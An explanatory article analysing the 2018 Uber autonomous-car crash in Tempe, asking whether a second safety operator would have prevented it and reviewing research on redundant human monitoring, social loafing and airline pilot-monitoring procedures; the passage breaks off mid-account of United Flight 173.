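With the smaller fleet, Uber could easily have provided a second operator for each car. CityLab put Uber's whole programme at about 400 operators and 200 cars, so an 85% cut would have left 30 cars. Working 40 hours a week, 400 operators could have kept two people in each of those cars day and night, with more than a third of their hours left over. But the fleet would have driven fewer miles, and Uber's leaders had spent the past year trying to increase mileage.

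According to Gizmodo Australia, the executives did not reply to the email, but Miller's superior said the team would review the issues. Miller left for another job soon after sending the email. Uber later said its internal safety review after the crash had taken the email into account.

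## Would a second operator have prevented the Tempe crash?

A second operator would probably have prevented the crash, mainly by making it awkward for Rafaela Vasquez to watch a video. A colleague who saw Elaine Herzberg would have had very little time to shout a warning, and the car might still have hit her, though more slowly.

### The six seconds before impact

Shortly before 10 p.m., the car was driving itself north in the right-hand lane of Mill Avenue when Herzberg walked across from the left, pushing a bicycle. This timeline combines the NTSB's final report with data from its *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation.

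| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | The car is 350 feet from Herzberg and travelling at 44 mph. Its radar detects her, and the ADS classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The ADS switches between "vehicle" and "other". It predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane. |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact. Herzberg has just entered the lane to its left. |
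| 2.6 | The ADS classifies her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 | The ADS places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The ADS recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | The ADS sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer left. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |
| 0.7 after impact | Vasquez brakes. |

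Each time the ADS reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. The car had begun to slow before the impact, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

Vasquez had looked down like this throughout the trip. The NTSB found that she looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, during her first loop of the evening.

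### How long a driver had to brake

Herzberg was in plain view from the moment the radar detected her, according to the NTSB. Investigators who visited at the same hour could see much further than the car's camera, whose video makes the road look very dark and shows her only about two seconds before impact. Four nights after the crash, Tempe police drove the car towards an officer in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The test was easier than the real situation because the car was going 5 mph and the driver presumably knew what to look for.

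The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, depending on when the driver could have been expected to notice the pedestrian. Drivers in a curve tend to look along their own lane, so even an attentive one might have missed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB subtracted the roughly two seconds the Volvo needed to stop, which left 1.9 seconds to respond after the curve. Counting from when the radar first detected her, it calculated 3.5 seconds to respond.

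These limits are stricter than they need to be. Subtracting the whole stopping time treats a braking car as if it were still covering ground at 44 mph, when its average speed during a hard stop is only half that. It is more accurate to subtract the stopping distance:

- At 44 mph, the car travels 64.5 feet per second.
- Tempe police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, which takes about 20 mph off its speed every second. It would stop in about 70 feet.
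- Subtracting 70 feet from 243 leaves 173 feet, which the car covers in about 2.7 seconds.

Full braking therefore had to begin within about 2.7 seconds of the car leaving the curve. The table shows results for other delays, calculated the same way.

| Seconds from leaving the curve to full braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | Car stops about 76 feet short |
| 1.9 (the NTSB's limit) | Car stops about 50 feet short |
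| 2.4 | Car stops about 18 feet short |
| 3.0 | Car hits Herzberg at about 24 mph |
| 3.5 | Car hits Herzberg at about 38 mph |

These results are for a car that stays at 44 mph until the driver brakes and then brakes at full force immediately. The real car was already slowing a little, which would have helped, but brakes take a moment to reach full force.

### If a colleague had kept her off the phone

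A second operator would almost certainly have noticed Vasquez repeatedly looking down. The phone was between the two front seats and was streaming the TV show "The Voice", according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018). Tempe police counted more than 200 glances towards that spot in 22 minutes. Call-outs would also have made it harder for Vasquez to spend a third of the trip looking down.

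The NTSB found that Uber also encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its rules. Nobody had ever reported Vasquez, and Uber gave her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. She may have behaved differently with a colleague in the car, but her clean record is weak evidence of that because she worked alone after October and Uber rarely checked its videos.

Vasquez has said that she was not watching the show. In *Death By Uber 1*, Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has worked as an expert witness, reports her saying that she was only listening to it and was looking at a second phone to follow messages from Uber managers. She told the NTSB instead that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Even if the account Green reports is true, a second operator would have helped, because talking to the base had been one of the co-pilot's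 duties and Vasquez would have had no work messages to check.

The operator might not have been alert even if she had put her phone away. Green argues in *Death By Uber 3* that people supervising automation respond more slowly than drivers, and cites a 2009 simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson. In the experiment, a vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before it entered the participant's lane. Drivers responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising an automated car took about 2.4 seconds.

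A response time of 2.4 seconds exceeds the NTSB's limit of 1.9 seconds. By the stopping-distance method, however, the car would have stopped about 18 feet short of Herzberg if the operator had started to respond to her as the car left the curve. An operator a little slower than average would have hit her. Green points out in *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time* that crash investigators often assume 1.5 seconds for an ordinary driver. With that response time, the car would have stopped with plenty of room.

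Green also describes a 2020 experiment by Fu and colleagues in which people supervised a simulated car that detected pedestrians. As long as the car missed some of them, participants stayed watchful and braked in time. After a run of trials in which it detected everyone, the car missed another pedestrian, and most participants' cars hit that person.

Vasquez's situation was somewhere between the two. She had driven the route more than 70 times, but her car was not flawless, and the ADS had handed control back to her 19 minutes before the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber had also used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for people crossing outside crosswalks. If Vasquez had been watching the road, she would have been better prepared than most people in a simulator.

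Tempe police were confident that an attentive driver would have avoided the collision. They estimated that the car could have stopped 42 feet before the point of impact, according to Equipment World's *Tempe Police*. The car covered 42 feet in about two-thirds of a second, so a slower reaction could easily have used up that margin. Still, an operator watching the road would more likely than not have stopped in time, and one who reacted slightly too late would have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed.

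### If a colleague had shouted a warning

Suppose instead that Vasquez had still been looking at her phone, but a second operator had been watching the road. The second operator would have had to notice Herzberg, realise that the car was not slowing for her, and shout. Vasquez would then have had to look up, spot the danger and brake.

This estimate assumes that all this takes 3.0 seconds from the moment the car leaves the curve. Nobody measured that time, but Vasquez's reaction in the crash suggests how long one part of it would take. She looked up about one second before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it, a delay of about 1.7 seconds. If she had responded to a shout at that speed, a second operator would have had 1.3 seconds to notice Herzberg and shout. That is little time for someone who also has to judge whether the car will brake by itself.

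In 3.0 seconds the car travels 194 feet, which leaves 49 feet for braking. It hits Herzberg at about 24 mph. At that speed a car has less than 40% of the energy it has at 39 mph, so she might have survived. But Green notes in *Death By Uber 4* that SUVs like the Volvo are more likely than ordinary cars to kill the pedestrians they hit.

Braking would also have given Herzberg about a quarter of a second longer to get out of the way. Green estimates that she was walking at 6.3 feet per second, so she would have got about a foot and a half further, which would probably not have been enough.

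The result depends heavily on when the second operator notices Herzberg. With the same 3.0-second delay, the car stops in time if the second operator spots her a third of a second before the curve ends. Spotting her that early is plausible, because the research on where drivers look in curves covers people who are steering, and a passenger is free to look elsewhere. If the warning comes half a second later than assumed, it makes almost no difference, and the car hits her at about 38 mph.

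A second operator who was reading a laptop might not have seen the pedestrian. Even after the crash, Uber ATG's *Public Safety Officials and First Responders' Guide* (2019) described the co-pilot's task as monitoring the automated driving system and annotating its behaviour on a laptop.

The laptop might have shown an object ahead, but probably nothing alarming. The ADS did not place Herzberg in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. The car was then less than 100 feet away and needed 70 feet to stop, so Vasquez would have had to brake within about half a second.

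A brake pedal for the second operator would have removed the slowest steps in stopping the car. If a second operator who was watching the road had braked 1.5 seconds after the car left the curve, the car would have stopped about 76 feet short of the point of impact, whatever Vasquez was doing.

### The automatic braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo already had a safeguard that could brake without anybody watching, but Uber had switched it off, along with a collision warning. According to the NTSB, Uber did this because of the risk of radar interference and because the car's brake module could not prioritize between Volvo's system and Uber's if both sent braking commands.

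Volvo later simulated how its system would have handled the crash. It created 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, with different walking speeds and crossing angles, and assumed that the driver did nothing. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before it. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear of its path in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

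Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. However, the NTSB cites a physical test that supports the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

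The warning by itself would have helped much less. If Vasquez had looked up as soon as it sounded and taken 1.7 seconds to brake, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph, almost the same speed as with the colleague's shout. Unlike automatic braking, the warning and the shout both depend on a distracted person reacting in a second or two.

Automatic braking was therefore a more reliable safeguard against this crash than a second operator's warning. But it wouldn't have kept Vasquez off her phone or told her that the car was about to run a red light. Uber could have used both safeguards. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority.

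Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its own software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked soon enough to avoid her. But Uber had revised that software after the crash, knowing what had gone wrong, while the Volvo system was already in the car that night.

### What the NTSB concluded about the second operator

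The NTSB criticized Uber's removal of the second operator for adding to the remaining operator's work and reducing redundancy. It considered the removal especially significant because Uber had already disabled or weakened other safeguards, and it concluded that the decision made Uber's poor oversight more harmful.

The NTSB found that an attentive driver would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but it made no such finding about a second operator. It also did not mention crew size in its statement of probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency as contributing factors, and the decision to send operators out alone could come under any of them.

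Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, was more direct in a separate statement attached to the report. He wrote that Uber had dropped the observer because testing was going so well and tagging had become easier, and he called this automation complacency by the company. His point about tagging matches what Uber told investigators, but his claim that testing was going well is harder to reconcile with how often Uber's cars still needed help.

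### Did the NTSB blame the operator too heavily?

Green agrees with nearly all of the NTSB's analysis but argues that the agency's finding of probable cause contradicts that analysis. The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to complacency that Uber had done too little to counter, yet it named her failure to monitor the driving environment as the probable cause and Uber's failings only as contributing factors.

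Green suspects that the NTSB chose the human error closest in time to the crash as the probable cause. He argues that this would be inconsistent, because Herzberg's crossing was just as close and the NTSB counted it only as a contributing factor. The ADS also failed in those last seconds, but the NTSB left that failure out of its probable cause statement. Uber had far more time and knowledge than Vasquez did to prevent the crash. Green thinks the company set her up to fail by removing the co-pilot and ignoring warnings, among other decisions.

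Jalopnik's *Uber Got Off Easy* makes a related complaint, that Vasquez might be held more accountable than the company, though it calls her "far from blameless". Her conduct went beyond the lapses of attention that monitoring research would predict, because she set up the phone before leaving the garage, knowing that Uber banned phone use. Boredom may explain why she wanted to watch something, but she could have chosen not to.

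Green's most doubtful claim is that Vasquez's looking away made no difference. He argues that very few people supervising such a car would have avoided Herzberg even with their eyes on the road, because of the poor light, her dark clothes and the slower reactions of people who monitor automation. But in *Death By Uber 3* he accepts that watching the road would have given Vasquez a better chance of avoiding her, and the 2.4-second response he cites there would have been just quick enough to stop the car.

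The claim also weakens his case against Uber. If watching the road could not have saved Herzberg, neither could a colleague who kept Vasquez watching it, and Uber's removal of the co-pilot would matter much less. That decision matters most if an attentive operator could have stopped the car, as the NTSB believed. On that view, the agency had good reason to explicitly list the removal of the second operator as a contributing factor, and could have done so while still holding Vasquez responsible for watching her phone.

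## When two people monitoring are no better than one

Two people monitoring are no safer than one if they look away from the road at the same time, and they can be less safe than one careful person if each relaxes because the other is there. The second person helps when one is watching while the other looks away. In Tempe, a shout from a colleague could have helped only if the colleague had been watching the road while Rafaela Vasquez was not.

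### How much a second monitor adds

Suppose each of two operators misses one hazard in ten. If their misses are independent, the second operator is equally likely to miss a hazard whether or not the first misses it. Together they then miss one hazard in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), a tenth as many as one operator alone.

Two people monitoring the same vehicle are rarely fully independent. Dependence is the degree to which one monitor's miss makes the other's more likely. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) considered a worker and a colleague who checks the work, and called full independence between them "most unusual".

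The final edition, from 1983, has a formula for each of five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) lists these formulas. In the table, N is the second person's own miss rate, as a fraction.

| Dependence | Chance that the second person misses what the first missed | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 20% |
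|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 1.45% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 5.5% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 10% | 20% |

With high dependence and an N of 0.1, for example, the second person misses (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 of the hazards that the first missed. The first misses 0.1 of all hazards, so both miss 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 of all hazards.

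The three middle formulas all assume that the second person will certainly repeat the first person's miss in some share of cases (one in 20, one in seven or one in two) and perform as usual in the rest. With high dependence, even a second operator who is otherwise perfect would catch only half of what the first missed. Brad Templeton's example of a second person who catches half of the safety driver's misses amounts to high dependence.

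The last column of the table accounts for social loafing, the tendency of people to put in less effort when they share responsibility for a task. Suppose an operator misses 10% of hazards when working alone, but each operator in a pair misses 20%. The pair still misses fewer hazards than the lone operator if dependence is low or moderate, but if dependence is high it misses 12%, which is more than the lone operator misses.

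These miss rates are illustrative, not measured in cars. According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann chose the shares in the formulas without a documented basis and recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. In 2021, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a newer model for working out how a first failure changes the context of later actions.

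Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the shares from data on students operating a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, mostly well above the handbook's low and moderate levels. But each estimate depends on one or two double failures among 12 to 16 students, and the paired actions were successive steps in a procedure rather than two people watching for the same thing. The table is useful for seeing how quickly the benefit of a second person shrinks as dependence increases, but not for predicting how many hazards a real crew would miss.

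### Why two people in one car miss the same hazards

Two operators can miss the same hazards without influencing each other, because some hazards are harder to see than others. Suppose one hazard in ten is so hard to see that each operator misses it 90% of the time, and each misses 1% of the rest. Each operator then misses about 10% of all hazards. Adding a second operator reduces the miss rate on the hard hazards only from 90% to 81%, so the pair still misses about 8% of all hazards, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

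Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and space, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibility. Most of that applies to a test-car crew, and several features of the job push in the same direction:

- Both operators look through the same windscreen, so darkness, glare or a parked truck can hide a pedestrian from both.
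- They have spent the same hours on the same loop and are likely to be bored and tired at the same time.
- They have watched the ADS handle the same situations, so they trust it in the same places. If it fails in one of those places, neither is expecting it.
- They talk. A conversation, or something odd on the laptop, can draw both of them away from the road at once.

In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, written for nuclear risk analysts, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace dependence to a shared mindset. If a crew has misread the situation, its later actions will probably be wrong too, until new information or a fresh perspective makes someone reconsider. They consider dependence likely when a checker looks over the shoulder of a well-known, trusted colleague and has no form to fill in. Two operators who share a car every day fit that description fairly well. The laptop can supply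 new information, but Whaley and Kelly note that this doesn't help if people explain the information away, as operators who trust the ADS might.

Dependence between operators can also work in a crew's favour. Suppose each operator looks away from the road 20% of the time. If they do so independently, nobody is watching 4% of the time, or about two and a half minutes in every hour. If the same things always distract both of them, that rises to 12 minutes. But a crew could deliberately ensure that somebody is always watching by having each operator say "looking down" and wait for the other to confirm before looking away. Swain and Guttmann recognised that one person's failure can make another's less likely, but left this negative dependence out of their model because they thought it rare in nuclear plants.

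### Experiments on crews and automated aids

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second crew member offsets people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. The details come from Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*. The participants were 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They flew four short simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid prompted them when they needed to respond to a gauge or the map.

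The researchers told everyone that the aid was not perfect but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to give a prompt six times and gave a wrong instruction another six times. In the pairs, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

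On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unprompted events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either. If two people each missed 1.85 of the six events independently, they would both miss only about 0.6 of them. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would probably have detected a benefit that large, but it might not have detected a smaller one.

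When the ADS fails to detect a pedestrian, nothing draws the operator's attention to the failure, as in the unprompted events. Training did not help with those events either. Participants who learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions than those with the usual training (an average of 2.59 against 3.84), but they missed just as many unprompted events.

In a companion experiment with 80 students working alone, those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid improved scores over the whole session because it was usually right, but students who had it were less watchful for events it did not flag. Together, the two experiments suggest that adding a second person does little to restore the vigilance lost with the aid.

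A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center found that crews of two professional pilots also made both kinds of error, but it had no lone pilots for comparison.

### The Berlin experiments on social loafing

Skitka's results do not show whether the partners put in less effort or whether both trusted the aid too much. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin measured effort directly. Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant, and one of their tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses of the state of each reaction chamber. To do this, they had to click to open the raw readings. The researchers recorded these clicks to count how often each person checked.

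Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, divided 46 participants into three groups. The first group worked alone. The second believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same system in parallel. The third believed this too, but also expected to be tracked individually and told their results. The second group checked less than the others and was more likely to miss a surprise failure. Expecting feedback reduced this effect.

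Domeinski and colleagues also found, in a 2007 experiment, that people check less when they have a partner. But two people who each check less may still check more between them than one person alone. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) explain that lone participants in both earlier experiments had checked almost everything, which left little room for a pair to do better. Their own experiment tested whether a pair checks more than one person.

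The study's 36 participants each had 144 diagnoses to check in about 48 minutes, and the automation never failed. Those who worked in pairs met beforehand, then sat side by side with a divider between them. The researchers told them not to talk and said that only the team's performance counted, so a diagnosis checked by either partner would count for both.

On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. Pairs checked 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner had checked. That was not significantly more than people working alone, and the researchers concluded that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person.

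The pairs may still have done better than the individuals. They left 19 diagnoses unchecked, about 40% fewer than the individuals' 32, and an experiment this small could easily fail to confirm a real difference. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and independently of each other, the pairs would have covered about 137 diagnoses, so they achieved roughly half of the possible gain. They also covered slightly more than the 120 or so expected from two people independently checking 85 each, so the shortfall came from reduced effort, with no sign that partners tended to skip the same diagnoses.

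However, most of the pairs' lead came in the first eight minutes. After that, the lead nearly disappeared because people working alone checked slightly more over time, while people with a partner checked slightly less. A test-car shift lasts far longer than the 48-minute experiment.

Participants with a partner did not report feeling less motivated or less responsible for the result than those working alone. If an employer asked its operators whether they were still trying hard, they might therefore say yes.

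*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments that counted both people's checks and the automation failures they found. People who worked with a partner and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined score was no better than one person's. When partners expected individual feedback, each monitored about as well as a person working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

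Whether a 25% drop in each person's detection rate cancels the benefit of a second person depends on how well each does alone. Someone who finds 60% of failures alone would find 45% with a partner, and the pair would find about 70% between them if their misses were independent. On the same assumption, people who find 95% alone would drop to about 71% each, and the pair would find about 92%, slightly fewer than one of them working alone. Loafing therefore does the most harm when the lone operator would have been very careful. Both pairs would do worse if the partners tended to miss the same failures.

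A common explanation for loafing is that people put in effort to the extent that they expect it to make a difference. One diligent person can check everything, so a second person's effort looks unnecessary. According to Cymek and colleagues, the political scientist Scott Sagan calculated that if each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

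### Evidence since 2023

Recent research has not overturned these results. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the quantitative studies outside healthcare and found only nine, most of fair quality. None showed that two people detected errors better than one. Two were about aviation, three were about chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. The chemical studies may well be the Berlin experiments. If so, the review adds less new evidence than a count of nine studies suggests.

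The evidence from hospitals is also thin. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024) cites a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors. Double-checking may be ineffective, or researchers may not have tested it well enough.

People seem to loaf with machines too. Pinker describes a later Berlin experiment in *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* People inspecting alone found an average of 4.2 of five errors, while those who thought a robot was helping found 3.2. Pinker also quotes Cymek as saying that radiologists slack off when they know a colleague has already checked a mammogram, so having one person check after another does not avoid the problem.

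The robot result suggests that a lone safety operator already has a partner to rely on, the ADS. Adding a person gives the operator a second partner.

### How far this applies to a test car

A second operator's most useful effect may be to keep the first one attentive, which the Berlin experiments did not test. The partners sat behind dividers and could not see or speak to each other, so neither could notice that the other had stopped working. In a car, a colleague would see the other operator take out a phone. Skitka's report also reviews older research in which people worked faster or produced more when others were present. Because the experiments tested whether a second person catches what the first misses, they offer little evidence about whether a colleague would have kept Vasquez off her phone.

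Responsibility is also shared less evenly in a test car than between the Berlin partners, who had identical jobs on the shared task and could each make a check that counted for both. Only the driver-seat operator can brake, and Vasquez alone faced prosecution after the crash. The driver therefore has strong personal reasons to stay alert, while the second operator can more easily assume that the driver has seen the hazard. Both operators could also die in a crash, whereas the students lost nothing if they missed a gauge.

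Other differences make the real job harder. Operators work for hours at a time over many months, and the Berlin participants with a partner were already checking less after 48 minutes. Operators also have to keep watching a road where nothing usually happens, and their looks are harder to count than clicks.

Skitka's crews resembled a test-car crew more than the Berlin pairs did. The pilot and co-pilot had different duties, only the pilot could act, and the co-pilot had other work to do. These crews still did no better than individuals. But they were students who were new to the task and had no call-out routine, so the result may reflect poor teamwork more than a limit on what two people can do.

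Two people monitoring might catch more errors if they talk to each other. *Design, Development, and Evaluation of a Crew Resource Management*, about training for train crews, describes simulator studies in which human errors went undetected, and suggests that call-outs and cross-checking might have helped the crews catch them. That is a reasonable guess, but the studies did not test it.

The best recent evidence suggests that talking can make pairs less accurate. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. The experiment compared two ways of working in pairs, so it does not show whether either is better than working alone.

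One reason may be that people who check together influence each other's answers. *Human Reliability* distinguishes independent checks from primed ones, in which the checker already has an idea of the answer. A call-out from the driver leads to a primed check, and the second operator may say "check" out of habit. The call-out can still reveal that the ADS has missed something, but only if the driver has seen it, so the second operator has to watch the road as well.

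### Individual accountability and separate duties

Cymek's experiments suggest that telling each operator that someone will review their individual performance and give them feedback is an inexpensive remedy for loafing. This fits an earlier experiment on routine error-checking, *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997), which found that accountability can increase both accuracy and time spent on the task. It also found that redundancy can strengthen or obscure accountability, depending on how the system works.

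Putting two people in Uber's cars would not have made supervisors review the in-car video more often, and each operator could have assumed that nobody would find out who had been watching.

Serious hazards are too rare for a company to score its operators by how many they miss. It could instead sample the video and check how often each operator looked at the road, or whether they called out ordinary things such as cyclists and stop signs, which appear many times an hour. Operators might respond by calling out everything, so a reviewer would also have to judge whether the call-outs were useful. The Berlin participants expected feedback once, at the end of a single session. If operators were told about reviews that never came, the effect of expecting feedback would probably wear off.

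Giving each operator different duties also discourages loafing, because nobody else will do the work if they don't. It may also reduce dependence. Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone checking the sums on a tax return, who is likely to repeat a mistake by adding a column in the same order as before and more likely to find it by adding from the bottom up. Similarly, an operator who compares the laptop with the street can catch errors that two people watching only the street would both miss.

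But separating the duties completely would leave only one person watching the road. Suppose each operator misses 10% of hazards while watching, and the misses are independent. If the second operator spends half the time on the laptop, the pair misses 1% of hazards when both are watching and 10% when only one is, or 5.5% on average. This matches the figure for high dependence, even though neither operator has reduced their effort.

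A company could divide the duties for most of the drive but require both operators to watch the road where missing a hazard would be most dangerous, such as near crossings or on stretches where people often cross mid-block. The second operator could delay typing until the car had passed these places. The company would have to make the second operator responsible for watching the road there, with the same individual reviews as the driver, because otherwise each could leave the watching to the other.

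## How airline crews divide flying and monitoring

Airline pilots, like test-car operators, spend most of a trip supervising automation. Airlines give the two pilots different duties but hold both responsible for where the aircraft is going, so that neither can leave the monitoring to the other. But accident investigators and researchers riding in cockpits have both found that pilots often fail to catch each other's errors.

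### Pilot flying and pilot monitoring

On a two-pilot flight, the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches that path and the aircraft's systems, calls out actual or likely problems, and intervenes if necessary. These definitions come from *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airlines. Airlines don't have to follow it, and each writes its own procedures.

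Either pilot can fly or monitor, regardless of rank. Captains and first officers commonly take turns flying, so the captain monitors on about half of all flights.

The pilot flying has to stay engaged even when the autopilot is on. Before doing anything distracting, that pilot should hand control to the other pilot and take over the monitoring. One pilot assigns control aloud, the other accepts it aloud, and they briefly review what the aircraft is doing. A pilot returning from a break gets a similar briefing.

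The monitoring pilot used to be called the "pilot not flying". The FAA changed the term in its *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003), reasoning that it made more sense to describe pilots by what they do than by what they don't do. Studies, accident data and pilots' own experience had pointed to the importance of monitoring. A new name does not make anyone more attentive, but it makes clear that a pilot absorbed in paperwork is neglecting the job. Uber's title "event tagger" named the second operator after logging, the part of the work that mattered less for safety.

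The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) went further and called the aircraft's path the responsibility of the whole crew. The agency wants each pilot to always know the current and intended path and to be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand.

### Changing altitude

Air traffic controllers tell crews when to climb or descend and to what altitude. If a crew mishears the number or enters it wrongly, the aircraft can end up at the same height as another one. The FAA gave an example in 2003 of how a crew can guard against this with the autopilot on. With the usual call-out near the end of the climb or descent added, it works like this:

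1. The controller assigns an altitude, and the pilot monitoring acknowledges it by radio.
2. The pilot flying enters the altitude into the autopilot, points to the number on the display and says what altitude they understood.
3. The pilot monitoring points to the same number and says what they understood the controller to have assigned.
4. If there is any confusion, the crew asks the controller.
5. When the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the new altitude, one pilot, usually the pilot monitoring, calls out "one thousand to go".

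If the pilot flying is steering by hand, the pilot monitoring enters the number instead, and the pilot flying checks it.

The procedure catches a mistyped altitude because both pilots look at the display, and it often catches a misheard one because each pilot says what they heard. It is less effective when a poor radio signal makes both pilots mishear the altitude. The pilot monitoring also hears the other pilot's version before giving their own, which could influence their answer, though by then the pilot monitoring has already acknowledged the altitude to the controller.

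The FAA advises pilots to answer checklist items with the actual setting, because "set" or "checked" gives the other pilot less chance to notice a mistake. Uber's co-pilots answered call-outs with "check", which has the same weakness. A reply such as "cyclist, 40 feet, right side" is harder to give without looking at the screen.

### Challenging the other pilot on an approach

Before landing, an aircraft should be in a stabilised approach, descending steadily at a constant angle towards the runway. Under the 2003 guidance, the aircraft should be on the correct track by 1,000 feet above the runway in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather, with its wheels and flaps set for landing and its speed and engine power within the approved ranges. It should be descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute. If it unexpectedly descends faster than that and continues to do so, the crew should go around,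 which means breaking off the landing and climbing away for another attempt.

If the aircraft drifts above the ideal path, the pilot monitoring calls "one dot high". A dot is a mark on the instrument that shows the deviation. The pilot flying answers "correcting" and brings the aircraft back. If the pilot flying does not respond to two challenges in a row, the pilot monitoring says "I have control, going around" and takes over.

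The FAA recommends that the pilot monitoring call out a deviation, then suggest a correction before taking control. It also wants airlines to specify which deviations require a call-out, what replies to expect and which conditions justify taking control. One such condition is "subtle incapacitation", when a pilot is still sitting at the controls but no longer functioning properly.

Written limits make it easier for a junior pilot to speak up. A first officer can report an instrument reading, such as "one dot high," without having to tell the captain that the approach looks bad. The limits also define when to speak, which makes it harder to delay.

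In this sequence, the pilot monitoring takes over after eight seconds if each of the two challenges takes two seconds to say and is followed by a two-second wait for an answer. An aircraft descending at 1,000 feet a minute loses about 130 feet in that time, which leaves room to recover at 1,000 feet but not just above the runway. In Tempe, the test car's radar first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so a second operator who began the same routine at that moment would not yet have taken over when the car hit her.

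### United 173 and the start of crew resource management

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when the crew heard a thump as the landing gear went down. The cockpit lights did not confirm that all the wheels had locked. The captain had the aircraft circle for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the 181 passengers for an emergency landing. The NTSB's *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) reconstructs the rest of the flight from the cockpit recording.

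At about 5:38 p.m. the captain told the airline that they had 7,000 pounds of fuel left and would circle for another 15 or 20 minutes. The first officer then asked about the fuel, and the flight engineer, the third member of the crew, said there were 5,000 pounds. Soon afterwards the first officer asked the captain, who gave the same figure and said the fuel pump lights were starting to blink.

The captain asked the flight engineer for landing figures based on another 15 minutes in the air. "Not enough," the flight engineer replied, warning that 15 minutes would leave them very low on fuel, but he worked out the figures anyway. When the first officer asked about the fuel again, 3,000 pounds remained. The captain sent the flight engineer to check on the cabin. When the flight engineer returned, he told the captain that they had about three thousand pounds "and that's it". The captain replied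 about which pumps to switch off if the landing gear collapsed on landing.

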